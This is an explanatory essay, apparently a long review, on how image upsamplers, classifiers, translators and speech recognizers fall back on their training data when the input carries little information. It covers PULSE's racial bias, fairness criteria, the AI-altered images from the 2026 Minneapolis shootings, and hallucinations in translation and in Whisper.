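Assogba and colleagues later ran PULSE on 30,000 celebrity portraits shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Even after they doubled the number of search steps, it returned nothing for 7,908 of them, or 26%. The groups of photographs that failed showed people in hats or sunglasses, people with a hand or microphone in front of the face, and people in heavy makeup or face paint. The best results were mostly for young or middle-aged people with lighter skin. These are impressions from browsing clusters of pictures, since the portraits had no race labels. But almost 90% of the people in the collection are white, so even if PULSE had failed on all of the others, a little over 3,000 portraits, most of the 7,908 failures would still have been portraits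 of white people.

So declining when no face fit the input caught things that StyleGAN rarely generates, such as microphones. It can't catch a wrong face that fits, and more faces fit a blurrier input. Almost any face could be adjusted to match a single brown pixel. The check is therefore weakest on the blurriest inputs, where the result depends most on the prior.

### The odds against a Black face

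StyleGAN's output gives a rough prior for faces. Considering only White and Black faces, the odds after seeing the pixels are

P(White | pixels) / P(Black | pixels) = (72.6 / 10.1) × P(pixels | White) / P(pixels | Black).

The first fraction is about 7.2, so White remains the more likely answer unless a Black face is more than 7.2 times as likely as a White one to produce these pixels. If it is five times as likely, which is considerable evidence, White still has a probability of 59%. If it is ten times as likely, Black has a probability of 58%. For Indian to be a more likely answer than White, an Indian face would have to be more than 21 times as likely as a White one to produce the pixels.

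Nobody has measured this ratio for the Obama photograph, so the calculation doesn't prove that the prior determined the outcome. Skin colour is one of the few features still visible in 256 pixels, although dim lighting can make a light face look dark. Most people recognize Obama in the small picture, but they already know what he looks like, and PULSE doesn't have that information.

The prior also suits only users who resemble the faces StyleGAN generates, three-quarters of which are white. Collecting representative data doesn't necessarily help. The Verge points out that a dataset matching the population of the United Kingdom would also be mostly white.

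### The likeliest face, a random face and PULSE's face

For the picture whose pixels favour a Black face by five to one, a program that always chooses the likelier group overall will produce a white face every time. Posterior sampling produces a Black face in 41% of runs, but it is less accurate. On pictures like this one, the sampler is right about the group only 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²), while the program that always answers "White" is right 59% of the time.

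Jalal and colleagues sample with a method called Langevin dynamics. It starts from random noise x₀ and repeats the step

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ ∇ log p(x_t | y) + √(2γ) ξ_t,

where y is the small picture, γ is the step size and ξ_t is fresh random noise. The middle term moves the picture towards something more probable given y. With that term alone, the program would climb to a likely picture and stay there. The noise keeps it moving, in such a way that over a long run it visits each kind of picture as often as the posterior says it should.

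PULSE does not sample from the posterior. A crude way to do that would be to generate random StyleGAN faces until one shrank to the right pixels, but this would take far too long. PULSE instead adjusts a starting face until its shrunken version matches the input. The result depends on the starting face and on which changes reduce the loss fastest. Most starting faces are white, and darkening the lighting may match the pixels as well as changing the person would. PULSE also doesn't look for the most likely face, because it treats all points on the sphere it searches as equally good.

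In the single-pixel test, PULSE returned 555 dogs from 625 pictures (89%) when its generator was trained on 80% dogs. Posterior sampling should return 80% dogs, and always picking the likelier animal should return 100%. When the generator was trained on 80% cats, PULSE returned a cat every time.

### What would count as fair

Some errors are unavoidable when the input has lost so much, so Jalal and colleagues ask how an upsampler should distribute them. Let x be the true picture, x̂ the output, y the pixels, and c_i one of several groups. They define four conditions:

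- Representation demographic parity: P(x̂ ∈ c_i | x ∈ c_i) is the same for every group. A Black user is as likely to get a Black face as a white user is to get a white one.
- Proportional representation: P(x̂ ∈ c_i) = P(x ∈ c_i). Each group makes up the same share of the outputs as of the inputs.
- Conditional proportional representation: P(x̂ ∈ c_i | y) = P(x ∈ c_i | y). The shares match among all the people whose photographs shrink to the same pixels.
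- Symmetric pairwise error: P(x̂ ∈ c_i, x ∈ c_j) = P(x̂ ∈ c_j, x ∈ c_i). As many Black people come out white as white people come out Black.

Parity and proportional representation conflict whenever one group is a majority and the program can't always identify it from the pixels. If 80% of users are white and the program gets 90% of every group right, white faces make up at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the outputs. The white share falls because a tenth of the white users is more people than a tenth of everyone else. To bring it back to 80%, the program would need a higher error rate on everyone else than on white users.

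Parity also depends on the choice of groups. If the program turns some South Asians into East Asians, those are errors when the two are separate groups but not when both count as Asian. So if the program is as accurate for each of the two subgroups as it is for white people, it is more accurate for Asians as a whole, and parity fails under the broader grouping. Jalal and colleagues prove that only a program that never makes mistakes could achieve parity for every grouping.

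Posterior sampling satisfies the other three conditions for every grouping, without needing the groups to be specified. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method achieves conditional proportional representation in this way. The symmetry follows because, once the pixels are fixed, the true face and the output are like two independent draws from the same distribution, so a Black true face with a white output is exactly as probable as the reverse.

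Two groups can have equal numbers of errors but very unequal risks. Among 1,000 users in StyleGAN's proportions, 726 would be white and 101 Black. If 50 white users came out Black, 50 Black users would come out white, which is 7% of the white users and half of the Black users. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that none of the conditions considers image quality. For two groups, sampling as if both were equally common makes the error rates equal, but it requires someone to name the groups and gives up proportional representation for the actual users.

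On real faces, Jalal and colleagues counted how often their sampler added or removed glasses, but they did not count changes in race. The sampler removed glasses from 10 of the 79 adults who wore them (about 13%) and added glasses to 8 of the 301 who didn't (about 3%). Their Obama comparison between posterior sampling and PULSE is less informative than their comparison with cats and dogs, because the two methods used different face generators.

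### Five methods on the same photographs

Laszkiewicz and colleagues did measure race. They trained DDRM, whose results on skewed data are described above, and four other upsamplers on both the balanced FairFace photographs and UnfairFace, their mostly white subset of FairFace. Two of the four were PULSE and posterior sampling. The third, pSp, trains a network to turn the small picture directly into a StyleGAN face, without a search. The fourth, fair-pSp, is a version of pSp that draws evenly from each race during training and uses a race classifier to penalize changes of race. All of them enlarged pictures from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128.

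Each race made up one-seventh of the test photographs. The "largest gap" below is the largest difference between any race's share of the outputs and that one-seventh.

| Method | Race changed, skewed training | Race changed, balanced training | Largest gap, skewed (points) | Largest gap, balanced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 29 | 11 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 24 | 10 |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 24 | 6 |
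| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 10 | 8 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 41 | 6 |

DDRM depends most on its training data. After skewed training, a single race made up about 55% of its outputs, and balanced training removed most of that excess. PULSE trained on balanced data still changed the race of 59% of the people, almost as many as before, but its errors were spread more evenly, which counts as less projection in the class-confusion table. Posterior sampling gave similar results with either training set, but its pictures were blurrier. None of the five methods passed a statistical test for parity or proportional representation, even after balanced training.

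Laszkiewicz and colleagues also tested the models on inputs meant to reveal nothing about race. They averaged all the test photographs of each race, shrank the averages to 4 by 4 pixels, and enlarged each one 100 times, although an average can still retain some skin colour. When the models were trained on skewed data, about 97% of PULSE's faces were labelled White, compared with 94% for DDRM and 71% for posterior sampling.

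The benchmark counts any departure from equal shares as a failure, but more than 80% of the training faces were white. A perfect posterior sampler with no information about the original face should therefore return white faces more than 80% of the time. By that standard, posterior sampling did not return too many white faces, but PULSE and DDRM did, even though DDRM was also designed to sample from the posterior.

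After balanced training, PULSE produced no white faces from these inputs, and nearly all of its outputs were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino/Hispanic. Similarly, it produced more dogs than cats when its generator was trained on equal numbers of each. The training proportions can't explain either result. Posterior sampling and DDRM produced nearly equal shares of every race except Black, which remained badly underrepresented.

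### "Enhanced" photographs in Minneapolis

In 2020, Menon and colleagues warned against using PULSE to identify anyone, since very different faces can produce the same pixels when shrunk. Newer tools have made this mistake easier to make. On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Social media users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask, and NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) shows the original frame beside the invented face. According to PolitiFact, the agent kept his face covered in the source video, and other altered pictures showed him smiling or with both hands on his phone.

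A mask removes more information than blur does. The covered pixels show cloth, which is about equally likely over any jaw, so the model has only its prior to go on for that part of the face. An unmasked face would also fail PULSE's check, because shrinking it doesn't produce a picture of a man in a mask. People might have realized that the tool was guessing if it had shown them ten different faces instead of a single sharp one that looked like an answer. In CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat describes people using such images to identify the wrong men, and says upscaling tools played a significant part in the misinformation.

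Later that month, federal agents in the city shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Someone used AI to sharpen a blurry frame of the video, and AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that the result reached the Senate floor. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* compared it with the footage. A close look at the altered image shows that a kneeling agent has missing and deformed body parts and a man's boot has become something like a jagged rock.

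The news channel MS NOW aired a subtler alteration, an enhanced portrait of Pretti that made him look more attractive, according to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026). The tool may have made his face more like the polished portraits common in training data, or its makers may think an enhancement should make people more attractive. One picture isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the invented faces of the masked agent don't help. That would require enhancing many photographs of known people and counting how often their faces changed in each direction.

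## Image classifiers: why distant inputs get the average answer

Unlike PULSE, which can only output a face, an image classifier returns a probability for every class on a fixed list, so it can spread its answer over several classes when a picture is unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions for such pictures are often less confident than had been assumed. The common belief was that classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence. As pictures become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards one fixed answer. That answer is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input.

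### The best answer without looking

Kang and colleagues define the optimal constant solution as

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and L is the loss. The inputs don't appear in the formula, so f* depends only on the labels and the loss.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Suppose the training pictures are 70% dogs, 20% cats and 10% foxes. A network that gives every picture the same three probabilities has an average loss of

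−0.7 ln p(dog) − 0.2 ln p(cat) − 0.1 ln p(fox).

The average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%. Giving each animal a third raises the loss to 1.10. Giving 98% to dogs and 1% to each of the others raises it to 1.40, because the loss is so large on the 30% of pictures that don't show dogs. The best constant prediction under cross-entropy is therefore the whole label distribution, not the dominant class.

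The constant prediction that minimizes squared error, (y − f)², is the average label. If a network trained to estimate age from photographs of people aged 20, 30 and 70 had to give the same answer for every photograph, its best answer would be 40, which doesn't indicate any doubt.

A network can also output both a mean μ and a variance σ², and train with the Gaussian likelihood loss, log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The best constants are then

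μ* = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ and σ*² = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ*)².

For the same three people, this gives an age of 40 with a standard deviation of about 22 years. A distant input should get a much wider range than a familiar one.

### Eight datasets and a score for distance

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training set in some way:

- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with test pictures corrupted to varying degrees
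- ImageNet photographs, with sketches and artistic renditions as the test pictures
- product photographs of household and office objects, with ordinary photographs, clip art and paintings as the test pictures
- two sets of ImageNet classes, one of living things and one of objects, with new subtypes of the same classes in the test
- skin lesions, with test images from patients in other countries
- faces labelled by age, with blurred faces in the test
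- Amazon reviews, with different reviewers in the test.

The image networks were ResNet and VGG, two common convolutional designs, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. In every test, the correct answer was one of the classes the network had been trained on. For example, a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. These inputs are out-of-distribution because of how they look, whereas the usual definition for classifiers requires a class absent from training.

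Kang and colleagues scored how far a test set was from the training set by training a second, simpler classifier to tell the two apart. The score is the average probability this classifier gave that a test example came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it couldn't tell the sets apart, and 1 means it always could. They then measured how far the original network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution. For most models they used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

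Predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution on test sets with higher scores. This held for images and text, three loss functions, and both synthetic and natural changes.

Outputs shrinking towards zero cannot fully explain why networks give distant inputs the average answer, because in networks that predict a variance, the predicted variance grew with distance. Shrinking could explain the result in a classifier whose classes are equally common, since scores of zero give every class the same probability, which is also the optimal constant solution in that case.

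The distance score has a weakness that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A test set of only the brown dogs from the training set would be easy to distinguish from the full set, so it would get a high score even though the network would have no trouble with it. The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is often less confident about those anyway.

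### How the signal fades inside the network

A network processes a picture in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called features, and computes

σ(W φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) is the list of features for picture x, W is a grid of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Only W φ(x) depends on the picture. The biases are the same for every input.

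Kang and colleagues explain the drift towards a constant in four steps:

1. During training, the weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training pictures lie.
2. The features of an unfamiliar picture lie partly outside those directions, so W φ(x) is smaller.
3. The loss repeats from layer to layer, and the signal from the picture keeps shrinking.
4. The biases then largely determine the output, and their combined effect is close to the optimal constant solution.

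The signal from an unfamiliar picture can shrink quickly as it passes through the layers. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two features. A training picture with features (3, 0) produces a signal of 3, while an unfamiliar picture with features (1, 2.8) has nearly the same total length but produces a signal of 1. If three successive layers each cut the signal to a third, 1/27 of it would remain.

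The researchers checked these steps on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. In the later layers, W φ(x) shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights amplify most. To test the last step, they set the signal at a late layer to zero so that only the biases produced the output. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale features to a standard size.

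Adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes calculated to fool a network, are an exception that also fits the explanation. On adversarial digits, the predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution, and the features were larger than normal at every layer. This is probably because the calculated changes line up with the weights.

Age estimation from faces was a more surprising exception. Blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding bright and dark specks moved them away and made the features larger. The network also estimated higher ages for the speckled faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore contain a strong false signal, and the distance score doesn't show which inputs do. The same researchers acknowledged exceptions in the title of an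 earlier workshop version, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*.

Other researchers have also found small features for unfamiliar pictures. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers features that clustered near zero. But *TAPIOCA* (2026) reports a transformer layer that lengthened features by a median factor of 1.22 for familiar inputs and 8.49 for very distant ones. This is the opposite of what the second step predicts, although a single layer doesn't determine the output.

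### What the theory proves

The proofs by Kang and colleagues cover a much simpler kind of network, which has no biases and uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The network sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Training uses the exponential loss, e^(−y f(x)), and gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

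The first result is that if the network fits every training example by some margin, and there are enough examples, then new inputs from the same source will on average have large features at every layer. The minimum average size grows with the margin.

The second result concerns distant inputs. Gradient flow favours solutions with small weights, and in deep, wide networks this makes each layer respond to almost only one direction. If the features of distant inputs have an average length of at most ε along that direction at any one layer, the average size of the output is at most about

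C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. The theorem doesn't prove that distant inputs miss the direction in question. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, based on their measurements. The bound is also loose. As L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, so even with ε at zero the bound never guarantees an output near zero. (An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter term that does vanish with depth.)

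For the third result, they add a single bias to the last layer and prove that it is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If those borderline examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution. This condition can fail when one class dominates. Suppose 90% of the training examples are labelled +1, but the borderline examples are split evenly. Their labels then add up to zero, so the bias is zero and doesn't reflect the imbalance. The theory therefore makes the match between biases and label averages in real networks plausible, but the evidence for that match is experimental.

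### When the average answer becomes the dominant class

With the 70/20/10 training set, a classifier whose signal has faded completely returns 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% fox. Anyone who sees all three numbers can tell that the prediction is uncertain. But many systems report only the most likely class, so they label every such picture "dog". A system that picked its answer at random according to the three probabilities would report "dog" 70% of the time.

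This can happen even when some signal remains. Suppose the classifier gives each class a fixed score equal to the logarithm of its share of the training data, and a clear photograph of a cat adds 4 to the score for "cat". To get probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The table shows the probabilities as the signal shrinks.

| Signal for "cat" | Dog | Cat | Fox | Top choice |
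|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 93% | 1% | cat |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 4% | cat |
| 1 | 52% | 40% | 7% | dog |
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | dog |

The top choice changes to "dog" when the signal falls below about 1.25, almost a third of its original strength. If the three animals were equally common in training, a signal of 1 would still give "cat" a probability of 58%. Balanced training therefore removes the pull towards dogs, but the classifier's confidence still falls as the signal weakens.

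The arithmetic resembles the posterior calculation for blurred cats and dogs, but blurring destroys the evidence before the program receives the picture. A sketch of a cat may be perfectly clear to a person, and the network loses the evidence in its own layers. Training on sketches would therefore probably help, while a sharper sketch might not.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, reach the same distribution by a different argument. If an unfamiliar input carries no information about the known classes, Bayes' rule gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. This is a strong assumption, since a wolf is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on dogs, cats and foxes but still looks more like a dog than a cat.

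This can mislead detectors that flag a picture as unfamiliar when its highest class probability is low. The fully faded answer has a top probability of 70%, so it looks more certain than the answer for a familiar picture that the classifier rates 50% cat and 50% dog. Jiang and colleagues subtract each class's share of the training data from its probability before taking the maximum, which gives the faded answer a score of zero. On a very unbalanced version of ImageNet, with the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the correction reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted only slightly, from 95.4% to 94.5%. A similar correction to a detector based on gradients reduced that share from 80.5% to 70.1%.

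We can test how strong the pull towards common classes is in practice by changing the training mix, as Jalal and colleagues did for PULSE. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, ran 300,000 outside images through two classifiers. One was trained on the standard CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, and the other on a version whose largest class has 100 times as many pictures as its smallest. That version is usually built so that about 40% of the pictures show airplanes, 9% cats and 0.4% trucks.

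| Answer | Share of answers, balanced training | Share of answers, unbalanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Cat | 20.4% | 24.9% |
| Truck | 16.2% | 3.5% |

The answers moved towards the common class and away from the rare one. But if the signal had faded completely, the unbalanced classifier would have answered "airplane" every time. It answered "cat" almost as often as "airplane", and "cat" was also the most frequent answer after balanced training, so the answers still depended heavily on which class the outside images happened to resemble.

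In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set three detectors to catch 95% of outside images and examined which ones got through. Those images tended to be assigned to common classes, as Feng and colleagues also report. For two of the detectors, though, the caught images had nearly even probabilities across all ten classes, even though the training labels were far from even. These models had trained on extra outlier images, and at least one method explicitly teaches the network to give outliers equal probabilities. The models may therefore have learned the even spread, so this result doesn't show how an ordinary classifier behaves and doesn't necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues.

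### A reward for abstaining

If distant inputs lead a model to the optimal constant solution, engineers can choose a loss that makes that solution a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. The model could name a class or abstain, and it received a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

With a probability p of being right, naming a class earns an average of

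p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4,

so it is worth answering only when p is above 80%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. A program that always names the same class without looking is right a tenth of the time and earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average.

The researchers compared two ways of training. The first network, the reward predictor, was trained with squared error to estimate the reward for each of the 11 possible actions, and the program took the action with the highest estimate. Its optimal constant solution is the average reward of each action, which is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the estimates moved towards those values and the program abstained more often.

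The second network was a standard classifier, trained with cross-entropy to predict the best action. The best action for a training picture is always to name its true class, so the optimal constant solution gives abstaining a probability of zero. When this network's predictions became less confident, they moved towards an even split between the ten classes, so the program kept naming a class and almost never abstained.

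On familiar pictures, the two programs earned about the same reward, but the reward predictor did increasingly better than the other program as the pictures became stranger. It came fairly close to an ideal program that the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar test pictures themselves, which a real system wouldn't have. Kang and colleagues say that specialized methods for abstention would probably beat the reward predictor.

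The standard classifier did badly partly because the program ignored most of its output. A faded prediction gives each class about 10%, far below the 80% needed to make an answer worthwhile. Someone who knew the rewards could apply Chow's rule with an 80% threshold, and the same classifier would then abstain on such pictures. The reward predictor has the advantage of needing no separate threshold, because the rewards are built into its training.

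Neither approach is safe when one class is common enough. With the 70/20/10 training set, always answering "dog" gets an average reward of −0.5, so the reward predictor would still abstain on distant inputs. If 90% of the training pictures showed dogs, the average would be +0.5. The optimal constant solution would then be to answer "dog", so the reward predictor would label distant inputs as dogs. The threshold would also fail, because the classifier would give "dog" a probability of 90% on those inputs.

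### Inputs that are distant in size

Some older results seem to contradict this. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Along any straight line away from zero, the network's output eventually changes at a constant rate, so it can grow without limit.

The two sets of results involve different kinds of distance. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every input number by ten multiplies every output score by ten. If two classes had scores 2 points apart, this would widen the gap to 20 points and raise the probability of the higher-scoring class from 88% to almost 100%. The proofs by Kang and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the magnitude of the inputs, and ordinary images have a limited range of brightness. A sketch or a blurred face is unusual in its pattern,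 not in the size of its numbers. A sensor reading or a sum of money can be far larger than anything in training, so a classifier is much less likely to respond to it with the average answer.

Normalization can keep predictions from growing without limit, however far the input is from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves this for infinitely wide networks by showing that a single normalization layer bounds the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how training on one input affects the prediction for another. But a bounded prediction can still be far from the average answer.

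Small features can also make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect. A common detector measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training classes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that halving the length of unfamiliar pictures' features made such a detector accept all of those pictures as familiar. Rescaling all features to the same length reduced this problem.

### Would an image generator do the same?

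No one appears to have directly replicated these experiments in 2025 or 2026, or to have tested whether image generators revert in the same way, although a later study found a similar pattern in finetuned language models. The definition still allows some predictions.

For a network that produces images and is trained with squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average of all the target images. This average is a blur that belongs to no class, and a user would notice it. For a model that learns a probability distribution over images, as diffusion models do, the optimal constant solution is the distribution of the training images. If 80% of those images show dogs, a model that lost the signal from its input would draw a sharp, realistic dog 80% of the time. A user couldn't tell from the picture that the model had projected the input onto the dominant class.

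Fading features can't explain every failure of this kind. PULSE never passes the blurred photograph through a trained network, so there are no features of the input to fade. CycleGAN removed tumours from scans that were familiar inputs, so fading is an unlikely cause there too.

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) proposes that a generator should return both a distribution over outputs and a separate score for how far the input lies outside the training data. The score should be much higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The generator could still draw a realistic dog for a strange input, but the user would also get a warning.

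## Translation and speech recognition: fluent text from meaningless input

An image generator that lost the signal from its input would probably draw something typical of its training images. Programs that write text can fail in a similar way. In 2018, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that when users typed "dog" into Google Translate 19 times and translated it from Maori into English, they got a warning about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Repetitions of "ag", entered as Somali, produced mentions of cubits and the "sons of Gershon".

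Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, told Motherboard that such a system learns to produce something that looks like human language, whatever the input. Sean Colbath of the research company BBN Technologies suggested that the output was religious because the Bible may have made up much of the training data for Somali, Hawaiian and Maori. These languages have much less translated text than English or Chinese, and the Bible exists in many languages.

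The evidence for this is circumstantial. Some of the Somali outputs resemble particular verses, such as Exodus 27:18, which mentions a hundred cubits, and Numbers 3:18, which names the sons of Gershon. But Google would not say whether it had trained on religious texts, and nobody outside the company could change the training data to test whether the prophecies stopped. Users shared the eeriest outputs without counting how often nonsense produced religious text. At least one output was bland, when a scrambled English question entered as Somali became "It is a great way to make it so much better." The Maori output mentions the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947, so it can't be a copy of scripture, though it may come from modern religious writing.

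If Colbath was right, religious text was dominant only among the translated pairs for these languages, not in Google's English text as a whole.

### How a decoder stays fluent without its source

Neural translators of this kind have two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a source x and a translation with tokens y₁ to y_T, the decoder computes

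P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x).

The decoder predicts every token after the first from both the source and the tokens already written. It receives information about the source through cross-attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the encoder's output than to others. If the source contributes almost nothing, each token's probability is approximately P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}), as in an ordinary language model of the target language. The sentences are still fluent because the earlier words are usually enough to predict a plausible next one.

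*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) measured how much the source and the earlier output each contributed to a prediction. When an unknown token in the earlier output made the translation go wrong, the source contributed little to the predictions. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, linked such failures to weak encoders and fragile cross-attention, so information from the source can be lost before it reaches the decoder or on the way.

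Training may also contribute. A decoder usually learns to predict each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it has to predict from the words it has already generated. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that a training method that avoids this mismatch reduced the share of hallucinations (translations unrelated to the source) by 11% to 21% on text from unfamiliar domains.

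### One extra word

Slight changes to ordinary sentences can also cause hallucinations. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues showed this in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, cited by other researchers as Lee et al.). They translated German test sentences into English and kept those that came out reasonably well. They then inserted one extra token, such as a common word or a punctuation mark, and translated the sentence again. They counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one.

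According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, this worked on 73% of the sentences when the network took the most probable token at each step. It worked on 48% with beam search, which develops several partial translations and picks the most probable at the end. A small Transformer, the newer design used in most language models, hallucinated about 15% of the time. Adding altered sentences to the training data reduced hallucinations most, but mainly for the kinds of tokens and positions used in that training.

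These figures measure invention but can't show projection, because a network would score the same whether it wrote a different irrelevant sentence every time or always wrote the same one. The hallucinations also included translations that repeated themselves or stayed mostly in German.

*On Exposure Bias* found more hallucinations with wider beams when using beam search on text from unfamiliar domains. A wider beam keeps some bad openings that a narrower one would drop. The words that follow such an opening can be so predictable from one another that the whole sentence becomes the most probable candidate.

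Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that small changes to memorized sentences were more likely to cause hallucinations than the same changes to other sentences. They trained ten models on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, and treated a sentence as memorized if models translated it much better when their subset included it. Adding a common word at the start caused hallucinations in 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, but in only 1 of 100 others. With a cruder measure of memorization, the counts were 8 and 4. The memorized sentences were often odd, such as a repeated "mjam" translated as "gobble, gobble". These are rare inputs that the model learned individually, and the experiment doesn't show that the wrong translations were common training text.

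### What bad training pairs do

Raunak and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to testing projection, because it changed the training data. They added 21,000 wrong pairs, in which the English was unrelated to the German, to the 160,000 correct ones. They arranged the wrong pairs in different ways, trained a model on each version and checked its translations of 21 German sentences by hand.

| Wrong pairs added | Unrelated translations | Exact copies of a training sentence | Repetitive translations |
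|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Different German, different English | 7 of 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Different German, the same 21 English sentences | 9 of 21 | 8 | 1 |
| The same 21 German sentences, different English | not counted | 0 | 16 |

The third row is the clearest case of projection in this research. Each of 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times in the training data, always with a different German source. The model gave some of those sentences as translations of German it had never seen. Each made up only about half a percent of the training data, but the test sentences resembled the German in these mismatched pairs, and the training data contained no other translations for that kind of German. When Raunak and colleagues ran the experiment from English into German, though, they found only 2 copies in 21 translations.

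In the second row, the model invented text without copying a training sentence. Training on unrelated English made it unreliable, but no single sentence was common enough to become its default output.

Ordinary testing would have missed both problems. On the standard test set, the model trained with repeated English sentences scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.7 for the clean model. The errors also spread when one model's translations became another's training data. An automatic search found 41 suspect pairs in the original data, 120 after the clean model retranslated it, and 688 after the model trained with repeated English sentences did.

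In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) looked for these failures without adding noise to the input. They tested M2M-100, a family of models that translate between 100 languages, on Wikipedia sentences. The models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of translations on average between English and languages with little training data. The median rates were below 3%, so a few language pairs accounted for most of the hallucinations. For languages with plenty of data, the rate never exceeded 0.03%.

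Some of these errors look like projection. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and the same toxic sentences recurred across different sources and models. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for these sentences in the web pages from which the training data was drawn. The models were probably reproducing training text, but a match doesn't show how common a sentence was in the training data.

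A smaller model called SMaLL100 hallucinated in only 2.4% of translations for the languages with little data. It trained on equal amounts of text for each language pair, which may have helped, but so may its much shallower decoder, which relied more on the encoder. SMaLL100 learned from the largest M2M model and repeated some of that model's toxic sentences word for word.

ChatGPT, which the researchers tested in March 2023, failed differently. It sometimes answered in the wrong language or wrote too much, and once it replied that there was no way to translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. Running the translation again usually fixed the problem.

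### Sentences that nobody said

Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, also has an encoder and a decoder, with sound as the source. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave it 13,140 short recordings from interviews, about 40% of them with people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%) included words nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these transcripts harmful, for example because the added text described violence or a made-up health condition.

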